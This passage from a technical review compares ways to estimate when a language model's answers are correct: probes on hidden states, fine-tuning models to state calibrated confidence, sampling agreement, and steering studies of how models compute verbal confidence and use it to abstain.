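The probe, which served as the student's teacher, had an average out-of-domain ECE of 0.062, about half the student's. On the math problems in MATH-500, however, the student's ECE was 0.053, while the probe's was 0.398. The student's AUROC there was 0.872, compared with 0.718 for the student without new numbers, although neither had trained on math in this experiment. Probe-SD also made confidences more coherent. When the original model rated several mutually exclusive answers to a question, its confidences added up to 229% on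 average. The student's added up to 138%, still above the maximum of 100%.

ConfTuner, which trains the final confidence with a Brier loss, is the strongest competitor. It had the best out-of-domain AUROC and Brier score, helped by a large lead in AUROC on SimpleQA (0.769 against 0.671 for Probe-SD). Its slightly higher ECE may be due to its starting point, because Xi and colleagues applied it to the reasoning model, not the base model. ConfTuner was better on all three out-of-domain measures when Probe-SD also started from the reasoning model (Probe-SD's ECE was 0.135, its AUROC 0.774 and its Brier score 0.154). ConfTuner also needs no probe. The comparison uses a single ConfTuner run, but it gives little evidence that a probe is necessary for good calibration on new questions.

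ConfTuner's weakness is that it trains only the final number. About 22% of its responses also mentioned a confidence during the reasoning, and in 28.0% of those the two numbers differed by more than 20 points. In a typical case, the reasoning ended with a confidence of about 60% and the final line gave 20. Among responses that mentioned a confidence during the reasoning, the rate of such gaps was 0.5% for the original model and 0.1% for Probe-SD. A user who reads both numbers can't easily tell which one to trust. Probe-SD avoids the problem by changing both numbers together, though a developer could do the same with targets from any other source.

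### A more precise label and a worse student

The two students with other targets went through the same sampling, filtering and training as Probe-SD. One learned to state the model's empirical accuracy on the question, and the other learned to state its sampling agreement.

The student trained on empirical accuracy had twice the out-of-domain ECE of the student trained on probe scores, even though empirical accuracy directly measures what the confidence should predict and was the more accurate label. Xi and colleagues compared the two labels by splitting each question's 20 responses into two halves. They calculated both labels from one half, compared them with the accuracy of the other half, and corrected for sampling noise in that second half. The root-mean-square error was 0.077 for empirical accuracy and 0.187 for the average probe score.

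The two kinds of label differ in how they order the training responses and in how their values are spread. Empirical accuracy is more extreme, with 57.5% of questions at 0.95 or above, compared with 41.6% for the probe. To separate these effects, Xi and colleagues trained students on mixed labels. One set kept the order given by empirical accuracy but took its values from the probe, so the response with the thousandth-highest empirical accuracy received the thousandth-highest probe score. The other set did the reverse. The last column shows how closely each student's confidence followed its own labels on 1,000 training questions:

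| Order from | Values from | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, out-of-domain | Correlation with own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical accuracy | Empirical accuracy | 0.096 | 0.228 | 0.858 |
| Empirical accuracy | Probe | 0.047 | 0.233 | 0.872 |
| Probe | Empirical accuracy | 0.075 | 0.145 | 0.903 |
| Probe | Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.920 |

The probe's less extreme values helped on TriviaQA but not elsewhere. Its ordering accounts for about 70% of the out-of-domain improvement.

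Most of this benefit came from questions the models almost never answered correctly. Accuracy was below 5% across all four students on 1,668 of the 3,000 out-of-domain questions. Those questions accounted for 92% of the difference in Brier score between the students in the first and third rows. On them, the student trained on empirical accuracy stated an average confidence of 29%, and the student trained with the probe's ordering stated 18%.

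### Whether students can learn only what hidden states encode

Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's labels are easier to learn than empirical accuracy. A probe score is calculated from a hidden state, so it contains only information that the state encodes, and a student can learn to recognize the same information in new questions. Empirical accuracy also varies for reasons the hidden state does not encode. A student can memorize that variation for each training question, but this does not help it with new questions.

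*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a related proof. If a training target depends on information the student never receives, the student's best prediction is the average target for the inputs it can't tell apart. For example, if two questions look the same to the student but have targets of 0 and 1, its best prediction is 0.5, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.25 however long it trains.

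The proof supports only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues wrote it for a teacher that sees extra material, such as the correct answer, during training. Their remedy is to train the student on its own empirical accuracy, the label that did worse for Xi and colleagues. With Qwen3-8B on science questions, this changed average overconfidence of 48 percentage points to underconfidence of 12 with one training method, and overconfidence of 13 points to underconfidence of 3 with another. Empirical accuracy is therefore a usable target, even if probe scores are better. The question, the model's weights and the sampling settings also fully determine the model's true success rate on that question, so the student is not strictly missing any information. The claim has to be that a model can't easily work out this rate while writing one response.

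Some of the evidence fits this weaker claim well. The students with probe-ordered labels followed their labels more closely. On 104 training questions that the original model almost never answered correctly, they missed their labels by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.27 for the student trained on empirical accuracy. The student trained on sampling agreement had never trained on the probe's scores, yet its confidence was closer to them than to the agreement values on the 20% of TriviaQA questions where the two differed most. On those questions, its confidence was on average 0.126 away from the probe's score and 0.415 away from the agreement value.

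The argument also has a gap. The probe reads the reasoning model's hidden states, but the student starts from the base model, so the explanation assumes that both models encode the relevant information similarly. Xi and colleagues describe their results as consistent with the explanation but not proof of it, and they used only Qwen to test how closely students fit their labels.

The training loss may also be part of the answer. Supervised fine-tuning on written numbers teaches a model to reproduce the distribution of those numbers, not their average. If half the questions in a group are labeled 100 and half are labeled 1, a model that can't tell them apart minimizes its loss by writing each number half the time rather than writing 50. Labels that are hard to predict therefore produce erratic confidence.

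Xi and colleagues found this pattern on MMLU. They shuffled the answer options, so empirical accuracy included some lucky guesses. The student trained on empirical accuracy had an ECE of 0.109, worse than the original model's 0.085, while Probe-SD had 0.023. When they repeated the same prompt, the first student's confidence had a standard deviation of 0.198, compared with 0.088 for Probe-SD. On questions where the order of the options changed the model's usual answer, the first student's average confidence was closer to its accuracy (0.51 against 0.44) than Probe-SD's was (0.62 against 0.45). But its individual confidence statements varied widely around that average, which worsened its Brier score.

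This would also explain why ConfTuner does well with single grades, the noisiest labels. Li and colleagues designed its loss to be lowest when the model states the average grade. Training a student on empirical accuracy with a Brier loss would help separate the two explanations, but Xi and colleagues did not try it.

Probe labels have a practical advantage whichever explanation is right. Training the probe takes about 10,000 graded answers. It can then score any number of responses without an answer key, whereas labeling 300,000 responses by empirical accuracy requires a grade for each one.

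### A training set without low confidence

Jon-Paul Cacioli encountered a different problem with training labels in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. After preregistering the method and success criteria, Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model from Google, to state the confidence that repeated sampling would indicate. The model answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each. The target confidence for each question rose with the number of correct answers, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Despite the paper's title, this target measures how often the answers were correct, not how often they agreed with each other.

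To avoid training the model on wrong answers, the plan kept only questions where the model's most frequent answer was correct. This filter removed 893 of the 2,000 questions, including nearly all those with low targets. Most of the remaining 1,107 had a target of 95%, and a model can fit such data by always writing 95%. After training, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence had fallen from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered rules, the project should have stopped there.

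In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new TriviaQA questions. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets scored 0.501, so the improvement did not come from learning the format.

The model still rarely expressed intermediate confidence. It wrote 5% on 494 of the 1,000 test questions and 95% on 498. It was right 22.3% of the time in the first group and 77.1% in the second, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. The training targets explain the two values, since 84.6% of the training questions had either no correct answers or ten. Accuracy fell to 49.7%, almost the same as with the filter. The filtered version had trained only on correct answers, so imitating wrong ones can't be the whole reason for the loss. A probe on the original model's hidden states reached a higher AUROC, up to 0.837, without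 changing any answers.

Xi and colleagues faced a milder form of the same problem. Ministral's uncertain responses tended to be long and state several conflicting confidences, so only about 19% of responses with probe scores below 0.2 passed their filter. They corrected for this by choosing the final 10,000 responses to match the original mix of difficulty and accuracy, which lowered the average ECE from 0.123 to 0.105.

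*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* introduces CalibSFT, which trains the model to state low confidence after a wrong answer without training it to reproduce that answer or the reasoning behind it. As in DCPO, the confidence target combines the response's grade with the model's success rate on the question. Since 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, CalibSFT also draws equal numbers of responses for each target value. When used before reinforcement learning, it improved calibration with all five training methods tested and left accuracy about the same.

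*Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) also uses empirical accuracy as the target but applies the supervised loss only to the confidence tokens. A second loss term penalizes the model for drifting from its original outputs.

Both methods need graded answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) avoids grading by checking only whether a second sampled answer matches the first. It pools these yes-or-no results over many questions and uses them to rescale a score calculated from a single response. One extra sample is weak evidence about any one question, but the pooled results are enough to fit the scale. Agreement tracked correctness across 36 combinations of model and dataset, though a model that repeats the same mistake would still get a high target.

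### Probe targets with LoRA

Cacioli's *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026) later replaced these targets with probe scores. It covers eight chat models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Their stated confidence averaged about 95% to 99%, while probes on seven of the eight had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.88. The method uses LoRA to train the models to state the probe's scores, which vary continuously, unlike the earlier study's two-value targets.

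In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the trained confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's discrimination. A figure above 100% means that the trained confidence ranked answers better than the probe did. The results were stable over six training runs for each of three models, with average AUROCs of 0.836 for Llama 8B, 0.801 for Qwen 7B and 0.771 for Mistral 7B. The method also worked on questions from other datasets, with an AUROC of 0.757 on NQ and 0.834 on PopQA.

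The largest models were harder to train. At 70 billion parameters, a two-stage version closed 66% of the gap to the probe, but only when Cacioli used the probabilities of the possible confidence tokens instead of the number the model wrote. A user who sees only the model's text would not get that improvement. The reported ECE of 0.042 was measured after Platt scaling, so it does not show that the models' own numbers were calibrated. Xi and colleagues provide stronger evidence of calibration because their students' numbers needed no rescaling, but their largest model had only 14 billion parameters.

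Cacioli interprets the original failure as a routing problem, in which the model contains information about correctness but that information does not reach the place where the model writes its confidence. The evidence comes from activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Patching at the confidence token transferred the effect in both directions and left 83% of answers unchanged, while patching in the middle of the question did no better than chance. These results support the view that the training mainly changes how the model reports its confidence, but they do not identify which components are responsible.

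## How the approaches compare on the same questions

Each approach has produced good results, but mostly on different models and questions. A probe's ECE on TriviaQA can't be compared with a trained model's ECE on HotpotQA, because the two sets of answers differ in how often they are right. To find out which approach tracks correctness best, researchers have to score several approaches on the same answers. Four studies did this and reached different conclusions about which approach is best. Much of the disagreement comes from choices that have little to do with the approaches themselves, such as which score to report, which layer to probe and whether to recalibrate the numbers first.

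### Two comparisons from 2024

Mahaut and colleagues compared methods on eight open models from the Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 47 billion parameters. Half were base models and the rest were versions tuned to follow instructions. The first test measured how well each method distinguished true from false short statements built from Wikipedia facts. The researchers made each false statement by replacing one item in a true statement with another of the same kind, such as "France" with "China" in "Victor Hugo was born in France". The second test used PopQA questions and measured how well each method predicted, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly.

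The probe was a small neural network that took hidden states from layer 24 as input. It was compared with verbalized confidence, the probability of "Yes" when the prompt asked whether the statement was true (or whether the model knew the answer), and the average probability of the tokens in the statement or question. On PopQA, the comparison also included agreement among ten sampled answers.

Each method's score is the area under its precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of accepted statements that are true, and recall is the share of all true statements that the method accepts. If 90 of the 100 statements a method rates most likely to be true are in fact true, its precision at that point is 0.9. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of positive cases. That share was 0.5 for the statements and between 0.11 and 0.27 on PopQA, depending on how many questions the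 model got right.

On the statements, the probe's AUPRC was about 0.3 higher than average token probability's. Verbalized confidence came close to the probe only for Mistral-7B-Instruct, and in every other case the other methods scored at least 0.1 lower than the probe. PopQA was harder for all the methods. The best probe's AUPRC fell by about 0.1, and the other methods were near or below chance for every model except the instruction-tuned Falcon-40B.

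On the statements, both methods that ask the model a question worked clearly better on the instruction-tuned version of each model than on its base version. Mahaut and colleagues recommended probes to anyone with access to the weights and labeled data. For those without such access, they recommended prompting an instruction-tuned model to judge statements. They expected the gap between prompting and probes to narrow as models got better at following instructions.

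The comparison favored the probe, as the paper acknowledges, because it was trained on about 54,000 statements from the same source as the test, while the other methods were not trained. AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores, so the results don't show whether any method was calibrated. The study did not include fine-tuning for confidence.

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, added fine-tuning to the comparison. They used Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat versions of all three. They collected and graded about 20,000 answers to questions from 16 datasets, and used them to train three estimators. Each one takes a question and a proposed answer and gives the probability that the answer is correct:

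- **Probe.** A small neural network takes the hidden state from the last layer of the unchanged model.
- **LoRA.** The same kind of network takes the last layer's hidden state, but training also adds LoRA matrices to the model, so the hidden state itself can change to carry more information about correctness.
- **LoRA with a prompt.** The prompt asks in words whether the answer is correct, and training adjusts the LoRA matrices so that the probabilities of the two possible replies give a good confidence. This is a trained version of P(True).

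They compared these with ordinary P(True), the model's stated percentage confidence and agreement among ten samples. They used two versions of MMLU, which was not among the training datasets. One was the usual multiple-choice exam. In the other, they removed the options so that the model had to write its own answer, and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged whether it matched the correct one.

The frozen probe beat the untrained methods on multiple choice, but good performance on open-ended answers required both the LoRA matrices and the prompt. Among the untrained methods, sampling agreement could be well calibrated but was poor at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Stated percentages ranked answers about as well as the weaker trained estimators, but they remained poorly calibrated even after temperature scaling, a correction with one fitted number.

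Across the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models, the ECE of the prompting methods did not improve as model accuracy rose. Their AUROC improved slightly, but even the best result was far below that of the fine-tuned estimator for Llama 2 7B, the weakest estimator that Kapoor and colleagues trained.

Trained methods are often criticized for needing graded answers, so the researchers also varied the amount of training data from 200 to 20,000 examples. About 1,000 were enough to beat the untrained methods and were almost as useful as the full set. More data kept helping, but the gains shrank after about 5,000. Training also needed a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions. Removing the penalty raised average ECE across the six models from 0.108 to 0.299, while AUROC barely changed (0.716 to 0.702).

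With these estimators, unlike with ConfTuner and RLCR, the original model still writes the answers and the adapted copy only scores them, so training can't make the answers worse. However, the developer has to run two sets of weights, and the score does not appear in the model's reply unless the developer adds it.

Two details of the study may have affected the results. The first is that Kapoor and colleagues asked for the percentage in a second message. Tian and colleagues had found that this gave worse calibration on TriviaQA, but Kapoor and colleagues saw no consistent advantage for any prompt. The second detail is that GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the open-ended answers. In a check on five subjects, the accuracy it measured differed from the accuracy human graders measured by an average of 8.7 percentage points. Grading errors would affect both the training labels and the test scores.

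### An audit of words, probes and samples

Ghosh and colleagues set their hypotheses and criteria for passing before they saw any results. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on six groups of 500 questions: popular and obscure topics from PopQA, SimpleQA, grade-school math, and easier and harder competition math. They held out 100 questions from each group for the final test.

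They first checked whether verbalized confidence stays the same when the format of the request changes. One format asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. Another offered five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". The last let the model answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If the three formats measured the same underlying confidence, they should rank the questions similarly, and the researchers had required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 for each pair. The results were far lower:

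| Pair of formats | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.13 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.07 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.25 |

Rank correlations tend to be low when one measure hardly varies, and 13,121 of the 15,000 stated confidence scores were 90 or higher. The scoring rule for passing allows a check that doesn't rely on correlation. The penalty for a wrong answer sets a confidence threshold, as in the tests that Kalai and colleagues proposed. With a 2-point penalty, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds, so a model with 90% confidence should never pass. But the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they stated 90 or higher. All of these models are small, and stronger ones may be more consistent.

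The researchers then scored three sources of confidence on the 842 test questions for which all three were available. Verbalized confidence came from the five labels, which they converted to fixed probabilities. Sampling agreement came from ten answers per question. The models got 28% of these questions right, so stating 28% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.202. The last column shows how far each source improved on that:

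| Source | ECE | Resolution | Brier score | Improvement on a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 | 0.031 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 | 0.050 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 0.056 |

Ranking the methods by ECE reverses their order by Brier score. Verbalized confidence had the lowest ECE because it stayed close to the average accuracy. Using ten bins instead of 15 nearly eliminated its advantage over the probe (0.033 against 0.034).

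Recalibration also explains much of the low ECE. Before scoring, Ghosh and colleagues adjusted each source separately for every combination of model and question group, using other questions from the same group. After this adjustment, verbalized confidence stayed at or below 0.50 in nine of the ten combinations that supplied the 842 questions. Most of the unadjusted numbers from the first format were 90 or higher, which would have produced a very high ECE on questions that the models usually got wrong.

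The adjustment can also improve resolution, because it gives each source the typical accuracy of each group. The source can then separate easy groups from hard ones even if it carries little information about individual questions. The correlation between verbalized confidence and the probe rose from 0.09 before the adjustment to 0.83 after it, and Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the increase to differences in difficulty between groups. Verbalized confidence may therefore carry even less information about single answers than its resolution suggests.

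The study is less informative about probes. Ghosh and colleagues trained their probe to predict whether the model's sampled answers would disagree more than usual, rather than whether they were right. It used the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. As one would expect, measuring the agreement directly worked better than forecasting it. A probe trained on graded answers, like Xi and colleagues', has a much better chance of detecting errors.

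Kapoor and colleagues found that agreement among sampled answers was better calibrated than stated percentages but worse at ranking answers. Ghosh and colleagues later found the reverse, and Xiong and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 fit that newer finding. Sampling depends heavily on its settings, which Kapoor and colleagues chose arbitrarily because a search would have taken too much computation. Open-ended answers also require another model to decide which samples mean the same thing, and its mistakes make the agreement score noisier. Sampling is probably better at ranking short answers, but it takes several times as much computation.

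### How recalibration changes the order

Any source of confidence can be rescaled if graded answers are available. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports results before and after rescaling for several sources on the open model Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers used Platt scaling, which replaces a score s with σ(as + b) and fits a and b to graded answers.

Both probes took as input the hidden state from the middle of the model, at the last token of the answer. One was linear and the other was a neural network with two hidden layers. Agreement and entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are, came from five sampled answers per question.

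| Source | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
| Entropy of sampled answers | 0.629 | 0.025 | 0.663 | 0.189 |
| Stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |

Before scaling, the neural-network probe had the lowest ECE, and the two probes had the best Brier scores. After scaling, stated confidence had a lower ECE than either probe. Entropy's scores changed the most. Raw entropy values are not probabilities of being right, so entropy's ECE before scaling mainly reflects the wrong scale. After scaling, entropy had a better Brier score than sampling agreement.

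The linear probe had the highest ECE in the table but the best Brier score, so its better resolution must have outweighed its poorer calibration. Stated confidence had the lowest ECE and the worst Brier score. This matches the results of Ghosh and colleagues' study. Two fitted numbers can match the overall level of confidence to accuracy, but they can't add information about which answers are wrong.

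Low ECE after scaling can also hide large errors on particular tasks. If a source is 15 points too confident on one dataset and 15 points too cautious on another, and the same confidence values occur in both, pooling the answers can cancel out the errors. The same researchers found this problem with the stated and sampled confidence of three models they accessed through an online interface. After scaling, ECE was between 0.04 and 0.09 on the pooled answers, but between 0.14 and 0.18 when they calculated it within each dataset. A user who works on one kind of task would experience the larger error.

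Whether to compare confidence sources before or after rescaling depends on how they will be used. A developer who has graded answers to the same kind of question can rescale the scores from any source, and so should choose the source with the best resolution. But rescaling stated confidence requires labels, and the main argument for asking the model was that it didn't need them. Without suitable graded answers, the developer has to rely on a correction fitted to other data. In Xi and colleagues' tests, Platt scaling transferred about as poorly as isotonic rescaling, with an average ECE of 0.294 on new factual datasets.

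The complementarity researchers also trained a LoRA estimator like Kapoor and colleagues', using only 348 graded answers. They compared it with agreement among five samples on 536 new answers from the same model. They averaged AUROC within datasets so that the estimator could not raise its score by recognizing the dataset. The estimator scored 0.728 and agreement scored 0.698, a difference too small to be statistically clear. The estimator's ECE was much lower (0.093 against 0.181), and it needed only one answer per question instead of five. Its ranking advantage was largest on two tasks that they classed as safety tasks, with an AUROC of 0.730 against 0.616. On one of them, the model gave the same answer all five times for 62% of the questions, so agreement could not rank those questions against each other.

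This supports the claim that a few hundred to a thousand graded answers can be enough. It does not settle whether LoRA is better than a probe, because the researchers measured the calibration of the two on different questions, and they declined to rank them. They also used both to decide when to take people's answer instead of the model's, and neither gave consistently more accurate results. The estimator's AUROC fell by 0.14 without the model's reasoning in its input.

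### Why some frozen probes transfer better than others

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the hidden states of an unchanged model are usually not enough for confidence estimates that stay reliable on new kinds of questions. Their probe did not transfer well from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, whereas their LoRA estimator with a prompt transferred well and even outperformed a probe trained on open-ended answers.

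Later work suggests instead that probes can transfer to new datasets. Xi and colleagues' probe, trained only on TriviaQA, remained well calibrated on EntityQuestions. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on general trivia and used them to predict whether models would answer correctly on various other knowledge datasets. The probes did better than the models' stated confidence in three families of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

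One difference between the studies is which layer they probed. Kapoor and colleagues used hidden states from the last layer. Probes on that layer were less accurate in Azaria and Mitchell's tests and often worse calibrated in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*. Xi and colleagues found that probes near the output also did worse on new datasets, because they were more likely to fit patterns specific to the training questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that predictive power stopped improving in the intermediate layers. Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 result is therefore good evidence against probes on the last layer, but weak evidence against using unchanged hidden states in general.

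Even a well-chosen middle layer does not guarantee good transfer. Among the 40 configurations that nearly tied in Xi and colleagues' TriviaQA tests, the worst for Qwen had an ECE of 0.164 on NQ-open, about twice that of the probe they selected (0.078). The worst for Ministral had an ECE of 0.217 on SimpleQA. These are still far below the ECEs of stated confidence (0.436 and 0.761), but a developer who tests only on TriviaQA would not detect the difference in transfer between configurations.

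The question formats also differed. The successful transfers were between sets of knowledge questions, whereas Kapoor and colleagues moved from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. A multiple-choice prompt lists the alternatives, so a probe can learn from how the model compares them, but an open-ended question may leave no such comparison for the probe to use.

Mahaut and colleagues provide evidence that format can matter even for simple facts. They trained their probes on the Wikipedia statements and tested them on PopQA items rewritten in the form "The answer to [question] is [answer]". AUPRC fell by 0.15 to 0.31, to between 0.59 and 0.81, where guessing would give 0.5. These probes used layer 24, so reading from the last layer can't explain the drop. However, the facts also changed between the two datasets, and the experiment does not separate that effect from the effect of format.

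Probes can work well in either format if they are trained for it. Xi and colleagues fitted a new probe to Qwen3-14B's answers on MMLU. Its ECE was 0.030 and its AUROC 0.857, compared with 0.085 and 0.729 for stated confidence. When transferred to MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten options per question instead of four, the probe had an ECE of 0.089, compared with 0.127 for stated confidence. Going from four options to ten is a much smaller change than removing the options altogether.

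Format can't explain the whole conflict, because Kapoor and colleagues' probe also did poorly on open-ended answers after training on them. The choice of layer is the more likely cause of that result. Fitting a linear probe to a middle layer on the same answers would test this, but Kapoor and colleagues did not report doing so.

The type of model could also matter. Xi and colleagues probed the hidden states of reasoning models after hundreds of tokens of reasoning, whereas Kapoor and colleagues used older models that answered directly. But Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues took hidden states before the model had written anything, and their probes still transferred, so written reasoning isn't necessary for transfer between knowledge datasets, although it may help.

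How much a model knows may matter more. In Mahaut and colleagues' transfer test, AUPRC fell least for the model that answered the most PopQA questions correctly, and most for the one that answered the fewest correctly. This is weak evidence because it rests on two of the seven models tested.

Mathematics remains difficult for probes trained on facts. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that their probe transferred poorly to questions that required mathematical reasoning. Xi and colleagues' probe still ranked math answers well, but its overall level of confidence was wrong.

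LoRA estimators can fail in the same way. Kapoor and colleagues trained theirs on data without code and tested them on 62 easy programming problems. For Mistral 7B, AUROC was 0.851, against 0.662 for P(True), and ECE was 0.214, against 0.702. For the chat version, AUROC also improved, from 0.471 to 0.702, but ECE worsened slightly, from 0.527 to 0.561. An estimator can therefore keep its ability to rank answers on a new task while its probabilities stop matching the accuracy there. These figures are rough because there were so few problems, but they fit the results on mathematics.

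### What each approach needs and where it wins

A linear probe on a middle layer is the best-supported choice for short factual answers if the user has access to the model's hidden states and graded answers to similar questions. For open-ended answers, Kapoor and colleagues' results favor a LoRA estimator over a probe on the last layer, but its advantage over a probe on a middle layer is unproven. For users without access to the model's internals, sampling agreement is usually a better way to identify wrong answers than stated confidence, if the extra computation is acceptable.

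The table also includes the two ways of training a model to state its own confidence. Xi and colleagues compared both training methods with stated confidence and a probe on the same factual datasets.

| Approach | What it needs | Where it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | Only its text output | Closed models, and users with no graded answers | Clusters on a few values and changes with the format of the request |
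| Sampling agreement | Text output and about five to ten answers per question | Ranking short answers without access to hidden states | Cost, and little information when every sample is the same |
| Probe | Hidden states and about 1,000 to 10,000 graded answers for each model | Calibration and ranking on factual questions, including new datasets | Confidence level can be wrong on a new kind of task |
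| LoRA estimator | Model weights, several hundred graded answers or more, and a second set of weights to run | Open-ended answers and changes of question format | Calibration can fail on unfamiliar tasks |
| Training stated confidence on grades | Model weights, graded answers and a training run | Better confidence in the reply itself; ConfTuner ranked answers best among the trained models on new factual datasets | Can reduce accuracy on some tasks |
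| Training stated confidence on probe scores | Everything a probe needs, plus fine-tuning | Lowest ECE among the trained models on new factual datasets | More steps, and worse ranking than ConfTuner on those datasets |

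## Why stated confidence and internal signals disagree

In the York example, the probe scored the answer 0.665 and the model wrote 85. Gaps like this have two main explanations. The first is that the model forms an internal estimate of whether it is right but loses some of the detail when it puts that estimate into text. The second is that the stated number comes from a different source, such as a learned habit of sounding sure, and would mislead even if the model reported that source perfectly.

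If a model's stated confidence is a lossy report of its internal estimate, a developer needs a finer readout of that estimate. If the stated number comes from a different source, a finer readout won't help, and the developer has to connect the number to a better signal or replace it.

### Weak correlations across 30 models

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, covering 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on ten tasks. On the eight classification tasks, each model chose an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Across individual questions, the correlation between this rating and the probability the model had assigned to that option averaged only 0.135.

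The correlation was 0.48 between averages for whole combinations of model, task and prompt. It was weak for individual questions, which is the level that matters to someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer. The instruction-tuned models were also worse calibrated than their base versions, with an average expected calibration error of 0.287 against 0.191.

Stated confidence correlates weakly with the option probabilities partly because it clusters on a few values. Models with more varied ratings had higher correlations, but their ratings were also further from the option probabilities. Prompts containing criticism, approval or even irrelevant remarks raised stated confidence and weakened its relation to the option probabilities.

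The ratings still contained some useful information. In a small test, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano. Weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence raised accuracy from 73.1% to 78.3%.

Some researchers call stated confidence a lossy channel, but they say their evidence is not causal. A weak correlation between stated and internal confidence fits just as well with the explanation that the two come from different sources. Option probability is also just one possible measure of internal confidence, so a model could be reporting some other internal estimate. To find out what stated confidence depends on, researchers have to change the model's hidden states and see whether the stated number changes.

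### Where the model computes the number

One way to do this is activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's hidden states while it runs. To build the vector, a researcher averages the hidden states from high-confidence cases and subtracts the average from low-confidence cases:

h′ = h + αv, where v = mean(h, high confidence) − mean(h, low confidence)

The coefficient α sets how strongly the vector is added, and a negative α pushes the model toward low confidence. If adding the vector at some token and layer changes the stated confidence, the hidden state there can influence what the model states. A probe can't show this, because it may detect information that the model never uses.

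Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind led three 2026 papers that use steering and related methods. The first, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), examines whether a model computes its confidence only when prompted for a number, or forms an estimate as it finishes the answer and retrieves it later. The main experiments used TriviaQA questions and Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 62 layers.

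The key position is the line break right after the answer, where the hidden state can't yet depend on a later request for confidence. Steering there still changed the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last token before the confidence number had the largest effect at later layers, 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect on the stated confidence.

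To test whether the line break stores a confidence or the answer's content, the researchers took the model's internal state at the line break in a low-confidence question and inserted it into a high-confidence one. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps in the other direction raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence caused some disruption but no comparable shift.

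Kumaran and colleagues also blocked attention, the mechanism through which one token's state draws on earlier tokens. Blocking the final token's direct attention to the question and answer changed the stated number in about 10% of cases, the same as in a control. Blocking its attention to the line break changed the number in about 21%. This supports retrieval, but the effect is modest and appeared only with a very short confidence prompt. With a longer prompt, the information may have traveled through other tokens. They regard retrieval as the main route, though not the only one.

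Another test checked whether stated confidence simply reflects token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's internal state at the line break explained 38%. Steering the state that produces the answer's first token had no effect on stated confidence. The model apparently evaluates the finished answer separately from generating it.

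This result favors the lossy-report explanation, because an internal estimate exists before anyone asks for it and influences the stated confidence. But the estimate isn't necessarily good. Stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.71, and the answer's average token probability did slightly better, at 0.75.

### How internal signals affect abstention

If a model has internal confidence, it might also use it to decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions. They first measured the models' confidence from the option probabilities. They then added a fifth option, to abstain, and told the models to choose it if no answer was clearly correct.

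GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it was allowed to abstain, it did so on 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. A 0.1 increase in the confidence measured earlier lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence predicted abstention much better than the difficulty or wording of the question did.

The causal test used steering, this time on Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered most strongly toward low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly toward high confidence.

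This result is less decisive than the size of the swing suggests. The researchers built the vector by comparing questions where the model strongly favored an answer over abstaining with questions where it favored one only weakly, so the vector may contain a direct push toward answering as well as confidence in the answer. They estimate that 67% of the effect came through probability moving from the abstain option to the real answers, but that is almost the same thing as abstaining less. Steering also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. When the model answered only a third of the questions, 59.2% of its answers were right, compared with 53.7% when it answered 93% of them.

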